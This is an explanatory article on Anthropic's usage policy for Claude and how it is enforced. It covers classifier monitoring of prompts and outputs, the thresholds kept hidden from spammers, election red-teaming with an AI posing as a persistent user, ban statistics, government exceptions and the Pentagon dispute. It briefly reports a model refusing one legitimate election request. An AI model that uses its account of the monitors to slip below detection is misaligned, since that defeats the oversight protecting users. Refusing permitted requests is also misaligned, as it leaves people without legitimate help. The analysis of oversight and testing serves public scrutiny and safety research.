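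A bank loses much of the saving from automation if a qualified person has to review every loan decision. The current policy's exclusion for fixed formulas lets the bank avoid this review if Claude only reads an applicant's income from a payslip and applies the bank's own formula. The bank needs a reviewer if Claude also assesses how reliable the applicant seems.

Of the people affected by these rules, job applicants whose résumés are screened by AI have gained the most. Suppose Claude ranks 300 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and rejects the rest unseen. In 2023, the employer could argue that a person had made the decision. Today the ranking counts as a high-risk recommendation, and it is hard to see how a recruiter who read only 20 applications has meaningfully reviewed it. The employer must also tell all 300 applicants that it used AI.

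In 2023, the maker of the sleep app had to guess whether tips on sleeping better were medical advice, and the Claude 2 announcement advised against such uses altogether. Since 2024, tips about caffeine and regular bedtimes have needed no review. But if the app tells a user to take a lower dose of a sleeping pill, that is medical advice, and someone qualified must review it. An app that reads a user's sleep diary and draws up a personal plan against insomnia is harder to classify. The 2024 policy excluded "wellness advice" on sleep from the review requirement, but the current one excludes "wellness content", such as education, and treats interpreting someone's symptoms to create a treatment plan as medical. The maker of such an app would be wise to have a clinician review the plans.

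## How were the rules enforced, who got exceptions, and what do critics say?

Anthropic leaves the professional review of legal, medical and financial outputs to its customers. It has no direct way of knowing whether a lawyer read a letter before it went out. But it can check users' prompts and Claude's responses, and its enforcement has concentrated on these.

### Classifiers, cautious answers and human checks

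In October 2023, Anthropic told the UK government that it ran classifiers, models that sort text, on users' prompts to find breaches of the policy. When a classifier detected a breach, Anthropic responded automatically in real time. It also kept track of users who broke the rules repeatedly. In some cases it blocked Claude from responding or removed the user.

Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, another of its answers to the UK government, describes a team of people who decided borderline cases and regularly checked whether the classifiers were sorting harmful content correctly. The team also kept adjusting the thresholds that triggered automated action.

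The Claude 3 model card of March 2024 described a milder measure, in which the system instructed Claude to respond even more cautiously when a prompt appeared to break the policy. Anthropic blocked the response only if the prompt was particularly severe, and could end a user's access after repeated violations. By then its classifiers were monitoring outputs as well as prompts.

The extra instruction suits a detection system that makes mistakes, because a crime novelist whose prompt looks like a request for help with a burglary still gets an answer, though a guarded one. Anthropic didn't say in the card whether it told users that it had flagged them, so the novelist may never learn why the answer was guarded.

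Anthropic also had limited time to find what the classifiers missed. In 2023, it generally kept user data for no more than 30 days on the API and 90 days on its consumer services, unless the user had broken the rules or requested otherwise.

The sanctions named in the policy became harsher in 2024. The 2024 policy replaced the warnings and adjusted safety settings of 2023 with throttling (slowing or limiting a user's access) and termination, and also listed suspension. The Terms of Service already provided for termination. Anthropic still listed warnings among its sanctions in 2025, and the current policy includes them again.

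In 2024, Anthropic could impose sanctions if it learned that a user had violated the policy. In a less visible change, it can now do so if it only suspects a violation. Anthropic was probably already acting on suspicion, because a company that bans hundreds of thousands of accounts can't establish the facts of each case first.

### Testing Claude before the 2024 elections

Anthropic began preparing for the 2024 elections in July 2023. Its testers tried to make Claude break the policy, for instance by asking for ways to keep people from voting. They also asked about candidates and election procedures to check for wrong or biased answers. Automated tests measured whether Claude treated political parties alike, how often it refused harmful requests, and how well it resisted producing disinformation or voter profiles.

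When Anthropic discovered political misuse, it warned the user or organisation and suspended access only in extreme cases, after a person had reviewed the evidence. It also used a classifier to identify when someone in the United States asked for voting information, and a pop-up then offered to send them to TurboVote, a service from the nonpartisan organisation Democracy Works. In May 2024, Anthropic added a similar pop-up for EU users that pointed to the European Parliament's election website.

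Anthropic gave no results when it described these tests in February 2024, but it now publishes some. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released that October, on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. The model responded safely to all the harmful requests and refused one legitimate request. In longer conversations, where another AI model played a user trying to wear Claude down, Haiku 5.5 behaved properly from start to finish in 99 percent of conversations on the API and 98 percent on claude.ai. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, did so in 93 and 87 percent.

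### Millions of bans, but few reasons

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. The table's figures for late 2024 and early 2025 come from these disclosures (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2025). The figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a web page that collects such disclosures.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
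|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

Over these 18 months, Anthropic reversed about 0.13 percent of its bans, and fewer than one in 25 bans led to an appeal. The low reversal rate could mean that nearly all the bans were justified, but it's impossible to tell from these figures how many people accepted a mistaken ban because they didn't know they could appeal or didn't think it worth the trouble.

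The totals also don't show which rules people broke. The policy forbids automated account creation and access from unsupported countries, so a large share of the bans could have nothing to do with harmful content. The totals don't separate businesses from individuals, or automated bans from those a person reviewed, and they exclude warnings and throttling.

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. The company found known abuse images by hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with a list of fingerprints of such images.

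### Exceptions for governments

The 2024 policy allows Anthropic to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal powers. Anthropic must first judge that the safeguards and the contract's restrictions are adequate to mitigate the potential harms, but no outside body has to agree. The current policy contains the same clause, word for word.

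Anthropic announced the first known use of this clause in June 2024, when it made two Claude 3 models available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, exposing covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activities early enough for diplomacy to work.

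The bans on disinformation campaigns, designing or using weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in force. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 on Anthropic's scale for ranking how dangerous its models could be.

Anthropic did not list the clauses it had relaxed. One was presumably the ban on tracking people's location or communications without their consent, since intelligence agencies track their targets without asking. The exceptions covered only foreign intelligence, so the ban still applied to US government surveillance of people in the United States.

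This limit soon caused friction with the Trump administration. In September 2025, the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic had turned down federal law enforcement contractors who wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Administration officials complained that the rules were vague and that Anthropic could interpret them as it liked.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

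The dispute with the Pentagon was far more serious. Claude had been the first frontier model on the US government's classified networks, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions in its contracts, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute was therefore over contract terms that were already looser than the public policy.

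In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts and later gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept it. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Hegseth publicly ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

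Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's refusal the same day. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the company supported using AI to defend democracies, and he accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that in a narrow set of cases AI could undermine democratic values, and that some uses went beyond what today's technology can do safely and reliably.

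According to the German broadcaster DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in either of the forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The government objected to letting a supplier set the limits. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department argued in a post, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, that military authority and operational control belong to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the government in court, objected to a supplier holding a "private veto" over lawful operations.

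If Parnell was right about the military's plans, the two prohibitions would barely have restricted it, so it is hard to see why the military needed to blacklist the company instead of buying another model. The government's better argument is about reliability. A commander can't foresee every situation, and people can disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance. It would be dangerous to discover in the middle of an operation that the model or its supplier applies the contract differently.

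Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on more than one legal power. The courts disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic by ordering federal agencies to cut ties with it or forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with it.

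On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic in a 2–1 ruling. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and, on reliability, warned that "overly constrained" models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

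The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former national security officials from both parties supported the request. Vincent reports that they called the security concern a pretext because the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before giving any formal justification.

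The request was still pending in the second half of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who writes the rules, and who answers for them?

The government's complaint about a private veto resembles Klyman's 2024 complaint, made on behalf of the public, that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use. Legislation had done little to change this. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the models. It doesn't require them to prohibit any particular use or to enforce their own prohibitions.

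China does prescribe content, in guidance from February 2024 that lists 31 risks developers must prohibit, including "subvert[ing] state power". The list is a good argument for leaving the rules to companies, because a government can use a category like that against its critics. Users can also switch to another developer, and their complaints sometimes get a company's rules changed, as when Anthropic relaxed its political rules in 2025.

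Klyman also criticised developers for rarely being open about enforcement. Anthropic has improved since then, publishing its ban and appeal figures and reporting under the EU's Digital Services Act. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of the company's own detection systems and reports from users. The problem is wider than Anthropic, and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 found that developers were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release.

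Anthropic has good reason to hide the thresholds of its classifiers, since spammers would otherwise stay just below them. That doesn't justify withholding the number of bans for each rule, because publishing that number wouldn't help anyone evade detection.

The policy also shifts work and liability to customers, who in 2024 had to arrange the professional review and answer for Claude's errors. One argument for this is that a customer such as a law firm knows its client's circumstances, while Anthropic doesn't. But classifiers designed to detect malicious use are unlikely to flag a wrong answer about a tenant's deposit, so the customer's review may be the only check. Anthropic publishes no figures on how many businesses it has sanctioned for skipping the review.

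### Too strict for researchers, too weak against abusers?

Klyman argues that these policies are difficult to enforce, and that enforcing them scrupulously can hinder research and other beneficial uses. Anthropic's own tests support the point about difficulty. When Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 control of a computer and asked it to carry out 112 harmful tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission, the model refused 82.6 percent, compared with 58.9 percent for Haiku 4.5. These tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products, so they show how many harmful tasks are left for the classifiers to catch.

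Anthropic has made concessions on beneficial uses. It has relaxed the political rules and now states that the policy doesn't categorically exclude any industry. This helps police forces and lobbying firms with ordinary office work, but does little for weapons manufacturers, since the policy forbids designing and testing weapons.

The ban on jailbreaking is still the obstacle for safety researchers, because the current policy still requires Anthropic's approval. Outsiders who want to show that Claude's safeguards fail must ask permission from the company they may embarrass. Researchers who don't ask risk losing their accounts, and a classifier can't easily distinguish a test from an attack.

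Anthropic's newer access programmes solve part of this problem. Users can apply to its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program for adjusted safeguards in fields where the same knowledge can be used for defence and attack. The policy also permits security research on systems if the owner has consented.

These programmes suit a security tester who needs working attack code to probe a client's network, or a biologist whose questions about a virus trigger a filter. They are less useful to someone studying whether Claude can be persuaded to harass people or spread election lies, who still needs separate authorisation to test this.
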